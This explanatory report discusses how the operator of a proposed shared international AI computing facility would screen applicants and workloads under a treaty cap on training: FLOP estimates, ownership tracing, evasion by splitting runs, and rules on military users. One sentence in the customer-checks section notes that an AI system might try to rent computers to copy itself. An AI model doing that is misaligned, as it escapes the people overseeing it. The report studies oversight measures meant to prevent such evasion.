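# Screening permitted workloads in a shared international AI compute facility

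## What a shared AI computing facility would have to admit and refuse

A pooled facility for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of one or more computing centres that several states own or run together and that researchers and firms from all of them can apply to use. The idea follows from proposals to limit AI by treaty. Each member state would stop its companies and laboratories from training AI systems above an agreed amount of computation, and in return its researchers would get time on shared machines for work that remains legal. The operator would have to screen each computing job, or workload, before accepting it. It should admit ordinary science, modest training and the everyday use of existing models, but refuse work towards weapons and training on the scale of the most capable current systems.

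Nobody has built a shared international AI computing facility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the technical options, describes international proposals for governing AI computation as conceptual or in early negotiation. Most also rely on tools, such as meters built into the chips, that are not yet good enough for governments to depend on.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

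Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, often many billions, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights by feeding the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the right one, and shifting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run or alter the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on far less data, to fit it to a language, profession or task. Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions, and it does not change the weights.

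Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the extra letter, is a speed: operations per second.) A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of data, in text usually a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also requires working out how to correct the parameters, which takes about four more. Inference needs only the first two, so it takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens operations. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations, but an operator can calculate it from the application form because the applicant knows both numbers before the job starts.

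The total number of operations does not distinguish training from inference once the machines are running, because a popular model answering questions all month can use as many operations as a large training run.

### Why a training cap creates demand for shared machines

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of the idea. It combines a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of computation with a promise to work on spreading the benefits of safe systems around the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed rulebook, a complete treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause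 human extinction. Under this treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The two would form its Executive Council, each with a veto, and appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates the controls. New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, mid-sized runs would need approval and small ones would not. No government has taken up the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing, and they call many of their numbers guesses.

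For a university or a small firm, the rules on chips would matter as much as the limit on training. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. A department with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into somebody else's data centre and use them remotely.

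The draft by Scher and colleagues would gather the world's AI chips into a limited number of supervised sites, deny chips to states that don't join, and offer access to AI infrastructure as one reason to join. Ownership of the chips would not change, and the draft does not propose a pooled facility, but a site shared by the members would be a small extension of the plan.

Many states would want something in return for signing. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A state with almost none would be giving up an industry it has not had the chance to build. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, therefore discuss a "Grand Bargain", in which states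 get access to the benefits of AI if they join safety agreements. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civil nuclear technology while trying to contain its military use. One of their options is a shared pool of computing power, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with access granted according to set criteria.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) relies on a similar incentive but would let compliant states import the advanced chips themselves. A shared machine gives whoever enforces the treaty more leverage, because the operator can close a state's account if it leaves the treaty, whereas the state would keep any chips it had imported. That leverage is a drawback for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may end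 up more dependent than before.

Some demand for shared computing exists even without a cap. In October 2026 Nigeria proposed that African countries pool their computers for AI work too large for any of them to manage alone (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an openly licensed model can be out of reach for people who lack the machines and skills to run it. A cap would add to this demand by ruling out large, unsupervised clusters as an alternative.

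Dennis and colleagues list several objections to sharing at all. One is that markets might spread the benefits of AI without help. Another is that sharing might narrow the gap between leading and lagging states, and so tempt the lagging states into a race they would otherwise have avoided. The first objection seems weaker under a cap, because the treaty would restrict the market in chips. The second depends on what the facility lets its users do.

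Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that the same computing power can train a new model, fine-tune an old one or run an application. Under a cap, this flexibility is also a danger and the reason to screen workloads, because someone could use an account to simulate proteins one day and train a language model the next. If the treaty put every large cluster under supervision and then opened one of them to anyone without screening, that cluster would be the easiest place to break the cap.

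Shared ownership does not exempt a facility from a plain cap on training runs. If the reason for the cap is that nobody knows how to build a far more capable system safely, having thirty states build it together does not make it safer. Some other proposals would treat a shared facility differently. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized powers to pool their computers to train frontier models, meaning models that match the most capable in existence. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* outlines a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, whose members would ban frontier training everywhere else. In both schemes, the largest training runs would take place at the shared facility.

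### EuroHPC, the nearest working institution

The European Union and its partner countries acquire and share supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. Canada became its 39th participating state on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026). This gave Canadian researchers and start-ups access to JUPITER, in Germany, and to the other EU-funded machines, according to *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026). JUPITER ranked fifth among the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2026, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, 2026).

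EuroHPC shows that dozens of states can share expensive computers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites it and American programmes as evidence that large-scale public computing already exists, though these programmes are still some way from letting users govern themselves. EuroHPC is a poor guide to refusing large training runs, because promoting them is part of its job. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), it runs "AI factories", the best of which suit mainly mid-range models, and supports "gigafactories" that can handle very large models from development to mass use. The EU plans up to seven gigafactories and expects to choose the consortia in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

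One provision of the regulation would carry over well to a shared facility. A gigafactory cooperation agreement with a country outside the EU sets out which companies from that country may use the machines. It also covers companies that people or firms there control, directly or indirectly, so access depends on who controls a company as well as where it is based.

### An invented facility and three applications

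Suppose that a group of states opens a pooled facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is not especially large. JUPITER has 24,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, and Abecassis and colleagues expect more than 100,000 AI chips in each gigafactory. Chips in a big cluster also spend much of their time idle while data moves between them, so suppose that the facility achieves 40% of its theoretical speed. Its output in a day of 86,400 seconds is then

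10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP

At that rate, the machine would take three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement's ban begins, and a month to reach 10^25. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) required about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figure, or two months on this machine.

The facility's size therefore does not prevent a run that breaks the cap. Small clusters do get some protection from their size, and the draft agreement depends on that. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. On the same assumptions, the hypothetical facility would need 28 hours. The states could build a smaller facility, but even at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, about 80 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a facility that small would be of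 little use to a continent's researchers. Any facility large enough to be worth sharing could break the cap, so the states have to control who uses it and how.

Now suppose that three applications arrive.

| | Applicant and job | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Time on the whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | University group, fine-tuning an open model | 70 billion | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 | 18 minutes |
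| B | Start-up, training a new general-purpose model | 30 billion | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 38 hours |
| C | State laboratory, training a biological sequence model | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 4 hours |

All three are below 10^24 FLOP, and the facility could finish them all in under two days. An operator who looked only at the FLOP totals would admit all three and worry mainly about B.

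Application A needs little compute, probably 64 chips for two days, but it starts from a model that took far more to train. The largest known training datasets hold more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Dennis and colleagues. If the original developer used 15 trillion, the first training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1,500 times what the university wants and well over the draft's limit for new models. The group would then leave with a modified copy of a model that nobody could lawfully train from scratch at the facility.

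Application B uses just over half of the limit and is the only one of the three that would create a new general-purpose model. If the start-up came back a month later to train the same model for as long again, the total would be 1.08 × 10^24, which is over the limit.

Application C needs a ninth of the computation of B but may be the most dangerous. It is for a biological sequence model, which learns patterns in DNA or proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. Such a model could help design a vaccine, and perhaps also a more harmful virus. This is dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. The draft agreement is of limited help here because it is meant to prevent superintelligence and bases its limits on the size and methods of training.

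The operator has to know who is applying, because the start-up may have an owner whom the facility would turn away under his own name, and a state laboratory may answer to a health ministry or to an army. The operator also has to know what the work is for, which it cannot tell from the FLOP total, and how much computation the project will use in all, including earlier and later runs. It has to know what code actually runs, because the form describes one job but the chips will execute whatever the user sends them, and 64 chips set aside for fine-tuning can do other things for two days. Who decides also matters, because the United States and China, which would hold the vetoes under the draft agreement, have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity. A start-up they refuse will want to know whether the reason was safety or competition.

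## Checking who is applying

Governments require banks to identify their customers, the owners of companies that open accounts, and the source of the money. These know-your-customer checks are meant to stop criminals from using accounts in other people's names. The operator of a pooled facility faces a similar problem, because the start-up behind application B may be training its model for someone the facility would refuse.

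### From banks to cloud providers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how the checks could apply to computing. They wanted the US government to make cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, verify any customer who buys a very large amount of computation. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim started from a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely. Egan and Heim thought renting was easier to control than selling, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time.

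One proposal was to start the full checks at about the computation used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could count a customer's computation without looking at the customer's code or data.

That threshold is too high for a pooled facility. Application B needs about one thirty-seventh of GPT-4's computation, and under a cap of 10^24 FLOP no lawful applicant would come near the threshold. The operator can use Egan and Heim's list of checks, but it needs another way to decide which applicants to check thoroughly.

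### The checks in order

The operator first checks the applicant's identity. Egan and Heim would ask a company for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. For key people, they would also ask for date of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. The operator then compares these details with official registers. Most companies have the papers ready because their banks require the same ones. The check does not catch good forgeries, nor does it catch shell companies, which have genuine papers but no business of their own. Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system might try to rent computers to copy itself, so the operator should make sure that a real legal entity holds each account.

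The next step is to find the beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control the applicant through however many other companies. EU anti-money-laundering law counts anyone who holds 25% or more of the shares, votes or other ownership interest, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024). For indirect stakes, the operator multiplies the percentages along each chain of companies and then adds the chains together. Suppose an investor owns 40% of company X, which owns 45% of the start-up, and also 45% of company Y, which owns another 20% of it. The investor's stake is

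0.40 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.18 + 0.09 = 27%

Neither chain reaches 25%, so an operator who looked at them separately would miss this investor.

People can also control a company without owning any of it. For example, a lender might have a contract that lets him veto the budget. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024) defines control as the possibility of exerting significant influence on a company and imposing relevant decisions within it. The European Union's *Article 51 Identification of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024) requires whoever does the checking to look for such control separately, whatever the shareholdings show.

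Ownership tracing fails when investors keep their stakes just below the ownership threshold or when a country keeps poor records. The European Commission can lower that threshold from 25% to 15% or less for companies with a high risk of money laundering, according to the law firm William Fry. American export officials treat a significant minority stake, or a board member shared with a restricted company, as a warning sign that an exporter must resolve, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports. A pooled facility could do the same.

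The operator then looks up every name it has found on lists of sanctioned and restricted parties. This check would be nearly useless without first tracing ownership, because a restricted firm can apply through a new company that is not listed. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) describes how firms on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to them, could keep creating affiliates that were not on it. In September 2025 the US government extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned, in total, by listed firms, but in November it suspended the change for a year. Even under that rule, Thompson Coburn (2025) points out, the government's combined screening list would not show the unlisted affiliates. A pooled facility also has to choose which lists to use. Its members could probably agree on the United Nations' sanctions, but China is unlikely to accept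 the American lists, which cover far more firms.

A company with acceptable owners may still be working for somebody else. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Such an arrangement needs no shareholding, so tracing the owners might not reveal it. The operator therefore has to ask who is paying for the project, who else will log in and who will receive the finished model. Egan and Heim would require a customer with unclear funding to explain it or lose access. Asking these questions is probably the weakest step, because much of the evidence comes from the applicant. Egan and Heim concede that a provider will struggle to verify what customers say about their plans.

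The answers put the applicant in a risk tier, which sets how much more checking it gets. For the invented facility, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Typical applicant | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Known university or public institute with a small job in a harmless field | Identity, lists, names of everyone who will log in |
| Standard | Private company, or anyone training a new general-purpose model | The same, with ownership, funding and end users |
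| Enhanced | Applicant with unclear owners or money, ties to a restricted party, or a dangerous subject | The same, with interviews, outside inquiries and a decision by senior staff |

Applicants will learn what the limits are. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. At the pooled facility, one owner could set up three start-ups, have each do 4 × 10^23 FLOP of the same training run, and pass the weights from one to the next. The model would be trained with a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, although no company had gone over the limit. To detect this, the operator has to add up computation by owner as well as by account.

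Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near their threshold, since most need either far less computation or far more. That seems wrong for a facility under a cap, where everyone who wants a large model has a reason to stop just short of the limit. A customer could also split the work across several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two organisations find the names they have in common without revealing the rest.

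Approval goes out of date, so the operator has to check again when the applicant gets a new owner or director, when a name appears on a list, or when the applicant asks for more computation. Egan and Heim would also recheck customers whose usage does not fit their stated purpose, and they propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the single run requested in application B would trigger the 50% warning. The main weakness is that the operator may never hear of a change of ownership. Requiring applicants to report such changes, with suspension as the penalty for failing to do so, would help, but the operator should still repeat the ownership check at fixed intervals.

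### What became of the American proposal

The US government began working on customer checks before Egan and Heim wrote. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before anyone could trace them. President Biden's order of October 2023 also called for reports on foreigners who used these services to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

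The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) turned both orders into a proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024. The rule would have required providers and foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). This would have been a large change for many providers, which had told the Bureau in an earlier consultation that they collected no uniform set of data on new customers, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Cloud companies opposed the plan, arguing that it would be expensive and that sophisticated attackers would fool them with fake identities anyway, The Record reported.

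The proposal seems never to have taken effect. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* (2026), by VOVE ID, a company with an interest in identity checks, still treats the final rule as forthcoming. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, a much weaker measure that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

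US export controls now require data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Until November 2026, the controls let data centres give remote access to customers who would have needed a licence to buy the chips, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that exemption. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

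The test is where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 989 × 16, or 15,800, units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

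The new rule is much narrower than the 2024 proposal, which would have covered American cloud providers' customers from any foreign country. But a pooled facility with American chips would still have to trace ownership, and the licence for the chips might also require customer checks.

### When a state nominates the applicant

Cloud customers usually apply for themselves, but the member states that paid for a shared facility's machines would probably want to nominate its users. Egan and Heim's scheme was not designed to handle the problems this creates.

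A government could front for a firm. For example, an industry ministry could apply to train a national language model and then give the weights to a company that the facility has already turned down. Beneficial-ownership rules are little help because they identify the people who own an applicant, and nobody owns a ministry. The operator would have to focus on who gets the results.

A university could give an outsider access to the facility. For example, a visiting engineer who works for a company in their home country might borrow a professor's login. The university would then resemble the foreign resellers of American cloud services that worried the Commerce Department in 2024 because they might not keep track of their customers. The facility could give each named person a separate account and hold the university responsible for all of them.

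The nominating state may itself be the party of concern. Incorporation papers, tax numbers and passports all come from governments, and a government that wants to hide a weapons programme inside a civilian institute can issue real ones. (Whether a military agency may apply openly is a separate decision.)

The nominating state could vet applicants with little extra work, because it has the company register and the tax files and can compel people to answer. But it would be judging its own candidate, and applicants with something to hide would seek nomination from the member with the loosest checks. If the facility did all the vetting, every applicant would face the same standard, but its staff could not demand records from a bank or a ministry and would have no intelligence service to ask.

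For anything above the light tier, it looks best for the state to vouch for the applicant and hand over its evidence, and for the facility to repeat whatever checks it can do independently and keep the right to refuse. This takes longer, and a state can still lie about things that only it knows. A written guarantee from the state would at least give the other members grounds to cut its machine time if they caught it lying.

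The EU's 2026 rules for AI gigafactories divide the work in a similar way. The operator handles ordinary admissions, but a public body made up of the European Commission and the states that fund the site must approve in advance any access agreement with outside entities that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests. The regulation from the Council of the European Union also requires the organisation that coordinates a gigafactory to be controlled, as defined in the anti-money-laundering law, by people or firms established in the EU. Companies from elsewhere can get access through cooperation agreements with their countries.

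The test for ordinary users is looser. To use the EU's own share of machine time, a user must live, be established or be located in a member state or an associated country. Unless the governing board adds a condition, a Munich company with an owner in a third country could pass, even though it could not coordinate a gigafactory. The participating states also get machine time in proportion to what they pay, and the regulation has no matching rule on whom they may admit. These gaps may be tolerable among EU members, which trust each other fairly well, but a facility shared by the United States and China should apply the control test to its users too. Nobody has yet tested the rules on a working gigafactory.

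### Researchers from the wrong country

One objection to these checks is that they will shut out researchers who have done nothing wrong. Egan and Heim list signs that should lead a provider to report a customer, including a board with significant ties to a "country of concern", a senior manager affiliated with a research institution there, and internet traffic that originates there. A provider could report a Kenyan laboratory on this basis if its director also held a post in Tehran. The problem would be worse at a pooled facility, because its members would disagree about which countries are of concern. The United States and China would both be members, but the United States would name China, and China might do the same in return.

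Risk tiers answer part of the objection. Egan and Heim propose light checks for cloud customers in general and thorough ones for the largest users. A doctoral student who wants four chips for a week could prove her identity and university affiliation without anyone investigating her co-authors. Tiers would also save money. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, and a research facility could not afford to investigate every student as thoroughly as banks investigate suspicious customers.

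Small jobs are not always safe, however. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive computation, and application C falls into this category. Eligibility for the light tier therefore has to depend on the subject of the work as well as its size, so some biologists will face long checks for small projects.

The facility could also stop using nationality as a stand-in for loyalty. Under the EU's test for users, an Iranian chemist who lives in Lyon qualifies as a resident of France. The American rule of November 2026 depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, so employing a Chinese engineer does not by itself bring a Canadian firm under the rule. The operator would still need to record nationality to tell apart people who share a name when it searches the lists. But nationality adds little as a reason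 for refusal once the operator knows who employs the applicant, who pays and who gets the results.

### Applications A and B

For application A, the university group's fine-tuning job, the operator confirms that the university exists and that the group leader works there, then collects the names of everyone who will log in and checks them against the lists. If the university is public, it has no private owner to trace. A research council pays for the work and the group plans to publish the result, so the operator puts the applicant in the light tier. These checks don't settle whether the group should have that particular model. If a company were paying half the costs in return for early access to the model, the operator would move the project to the standard tier and check the company as well.

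Application B starts in the standard tier because a private company wants to train a new general-purpose model. Its papers are in order, but the ownership check shows that the investor with 27%, who is not on any list himself, sits on the board of a company that is. This link warrants more questions, so the application moves to the enhanced tier. The operator asks where the investor's money came from, whether he can veto decisions and whether any contract gives him or the restricted company a copy of the weights. It also searches its records for other applicants in which he has a stake.

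If the start-up cannot show who will receive the model, the operator should refuse the application. If the operator can confirm the start-up's answers, it can pass the project on for technical review, count the computation against the investor's other companies and require notice of any change in ownership. If the investor bought out the founders halfway through the run, the operator would pause the account and trace the ownership again.

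## Deciding whether military and security agencies may use the facility

Application C comes from a state laboratory that may report to an army. The operator therefore needs to know whether armies may use the machines at all. The member states should settle this in the facility's founding treaty. If they left the decision to the operator, it would look like it was taking sides when it admitted one army and refused another.

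The facility could adopt one of three rules, or combine them. A ban on military users would exclude defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies, whatever they want to compute. A ban on weapons work would prevent anyone from using the machines to develop or operate weapons, but would allow an army to run a harmless project. An openness rule would require applicants, as a condition of admission, to publish their results or show them to inspectors.

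### Four applicants under the three rules

| Applicant | Ban on military users | Ban on weapons work | Openness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military hospital, training a model to read scans of burns | Refuse | Admit | Admit if inspectors can examine the model, since patient records must stay private |
| Weather service run by an air force | Refuse | Admit, unless the ban covers planning air strikes | Admit for public forecasts, refuse for secret ones |
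| Civilian university with a defence contract | Admit | Depends on the project | Refuse if the ministry can block both publication and inspection |
| Application C, a biological sequence model | Depends on who runs the laboratory | Admit if the purpose is vaccines | Publication could make the danger worse |

A ban on military users is the easiest rule to apply, because the operator already knows from the ownership check who controls the applicant. But it would exclude a defence ministry hospital whose work could help any burns patient, while admitting a university that is designing drone guidance for the same ministry. Extending the ban to every institution that takes defence money would exclude the drone project, but it would also exclude a university's linguists because its engineers have a contract with the navy.

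A ban on weapons work handles the hospital and the university more sensibly. The weather service is a harder case, because the same forecast is useful to airliners and bombers. The ban also would not cover an intelligence agency that runs a language model over millions of phone calls, since that is spying and not weapons work, so the treaty would have to address surveillance separately. The operator would also depend heavily on the applicant's own account of what the work is for.

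The openness rule works best for the weather service. If the air force publishes its forecasts, farmers and airlines benefit too, and if it wants a secret forecast for one valley, the operator can refuse. For application C, however, publishing the weights would give the model to anyone who wanted to design a more harmful virus. Inspection avoids this, but the inspectors would need to understand the biology, so the facility's review board should do the inspecting. Banning military users would not help much, since the model would be just as dangerous if a careless health ministry had it.

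### Peaceful-use clauses in physics and nuclear energy

CERN has combined two of these rules, a ban on military work and an openness requirement, since the 1950s. Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) provides that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The article does not exclude military users as such, so a physicist employed by a navy could take part in an open experiment. But "military requirements" covers more than weapons, and an air force's forecasts for its own pilots would probably fall under it.

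The clause is easier to follow at CERN than it would be at a pooled computing facility, which could host almost any kind of work. The same article confines CERN to research on high-energy particles and closely related work, which few armies need.

Article III of the CERN Convention lets a member state withhold any information whose disclosure the state considers contrary to its security interests. CERN can accept this because it does no military work. If a facility that admitted military users copied the exemption, an applicant could use it to withhold the information the operator needs for screening.

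Under Article XI of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state that wants the agency's help with a nuclear project must promise that the help will not further any military purpose. It must also accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, which its project agreement with the IAEA sets out. Military use is therefore broadly banned, and inspectors check compliance. Scher and colleagues make the same comparison for AI chips, which a state may keep using as long as somebody can verify that the use is permitted. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can weigh and count uranium, whereas anyone with access to a trained model can copy it and leave the original in place.

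*Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes the "civil clauses" of German universities, which are voluntary commitments to do only civilian and peaceful research. They go back to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946. The paper supports keeping the clauses, which are under pressure. In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a German research centre whose guiding principles call for peaceful research, opened a discussion about whether to allow military work. Opponents of allowing it launched a petition soon afterwards.

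Japan has already debated whether civilian universities should accept defence contracts. The Science Council of Japan pledged in 1950 never to engage in research for war. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time, choosing projects likely to have uses in military equipment. In 2017 the Council repeated its pledge, objected to the government's interventions in the research, and asked for more money for civilian fields, where scientists work independently and can publish without restriction. The operators of a pooled facility could similarly ask who directs the work under a defence contract and who can stop the university from publishing it.

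### The European Union's opening to defence

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires the research it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, adopted on 19 December 2025, keeps that principle but makes exceptions for the EIC Accelerator, a scheme for start-ups and other small firms with risky inventions. Accelerator projects may now have potential dual-use applications as long as they also advance a civilian use. A branch of the scheme that invests in growing companies may support critical defence technologies outright.

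The regulation went much further in opening the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for computing and other digital infrastructure, to defence. Supporting dual-use projects is now a general aim of the programme, and defence is among the public services it can help adopt AI and supercomputing. The regulation also added AI factories and gigafactories to the programme's objectives. Its preamble calls for gigafactories to become key infrastructure for AI in defence technologies.

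The December regulation affects the EuroHPC machines only through their funding. It amended five laws, but not the one that governs EuroHPC, so it did not change who may use JUPITER. The EU contributes up to €4.12 billion to EuroHPC, according to the Council of the European Union. About 60% of that comes from Digital Europe and the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure fund that the regulation also extended, with defence in mind, to gigafactories. The other 40% comes from Horizon Europe, where the civil-only principle still applies except in the Accelerator.

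EuroHPC's own rules changed a month later, in January 2026. The amendment includes "security-use needs" among the needs that European computing systems should address, alongside scientific and industrial ones. It requires EuroHPC's governing board to write specific rules for giving the EU's share of gigafactory time to projects "related to security". The amendment does not define security, so the term could cover projects from a cyber-defence centre, a police force or an army. The amended article on access opens the supercomputers to public and private users without mentioning the military. But the rest of the 2021 regulation still applies, so this omission alone does not give armies a right to use them.

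A civil-only rule can therefore weaken quickly when governments feel threatened. The preamble to the December regulation cites Russia's war against Ukraine as the reason for the exceptions. CERN's clause may have lasted partly because it is harder to change, since every member state must accept an amendment to the Convention in writing. If the members of a pooled facility want their rule on military work to last, they should require the same unanimous written acceptance to change it.

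### Whether to let armies in

The main argument for admitting military and security agencies is that governments may refuse to join if their armies cannot use the facility. Scher and colleagues expect states with substantial economic and military resources to join their proposed agreement only if it suits those states' national security and economic interests. CERN's founders accepted a ban on military work, but they kept their own accelerators.

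A ban on military and security agencies would affect some members much more than others. Since the draft agreement leaves large data centres in place, the American and Chinese armed forces could continue to use those in their own countries, and exclusion from the shared facility would affect them little. A small state with no large data centre lacks that option, so its military hospital might have nowhere else to run its workloads.

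The chance to monitor armies is a weaker reason to admit them than it seems. Supporters of admission can argue that an army that trains its models at the facility has to submit to the operator's checks, while one that is refused might build a secret cluster instead. But an army can bring its harmless projects to the facility and do its weapons work secretly elsewhere, so admitting it does not reveal much about that work. And if the treaty works, an army that is refused will usually turn to a declared national site, which inspectors also monitor.

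One argument against admission is that members would be paying for each other's weapons. By Scher and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so the chips in the hypothetical facility would cost about $310 million. If thirty states split that equally and one state's army used a tenth of the machine, the other 29 states would have paid about $30 million of the $31 million for the chips it used. Giving each state machine time in proportion to its contribution, as the EU does with gigafactories, would remove most of this subsidy. An indirect subsidy would remain, because an army that moved its weather models to the shared facility would free its own chips for missile design.

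Secrecy is the more serious problem, because screening only works if the applicant answers questions, and an army may be legally barred from telling foreigners what a project is for. The reviewers would come from many countries, perhaps including the army's likely opponents. If the operator accepted vague summaries of classified projects, an applicant could get a weapons programme past the screening by saying the details were classified.

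### Different checks for sensitive sites

The draft agreement offers a compromise for sites that a state does not want foreigners to see. The technical body would adapt its monitoring to how likely a site's chips are to run AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. At sensitive sites, inspectors would rely more on automated and technical checks, have less physical access and follow stricter security procedures.

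The state would still have to switch off the chips if the technical body decided that its methods could not provide enough assurance about what they were doing. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Application C would use six times that amount, so an Indian army laboratory that ran it would have to let both countries' inspectors examine its code and data. The inspectors would work under supervision and could not take any data away. The commentary lists classified material among the things these precautions should protect. The laboratory could refuse to show its data, but the technical body could then refuse the run.

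The draft's weakness is that it gives inspectors less access at the sites where rivals are most likely to suspect cheating. Scher and colleagues themselves think reliable monitoring will probably require physical access at first, and that chip-based methods good enough to replace it may take two to five more years to develop. Until then, a state would have to accept weaker evidence about its rivals' military sites than about their universities.

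The compromise is still useful for a pooled facility, because a state could keep classified work at its own declared site, under the special checks, and send only open projects to the shared machines. Building a secret military wing inside the facility would be worse, since the other members would own a building that their inspectors could not fully enter.

### When a military customer rejects the conditions

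Admitting armies on condition that they avoid certain uses assumes that they will accept the condition, and in 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept such limits from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic allowed national-security use but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans in its terms. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

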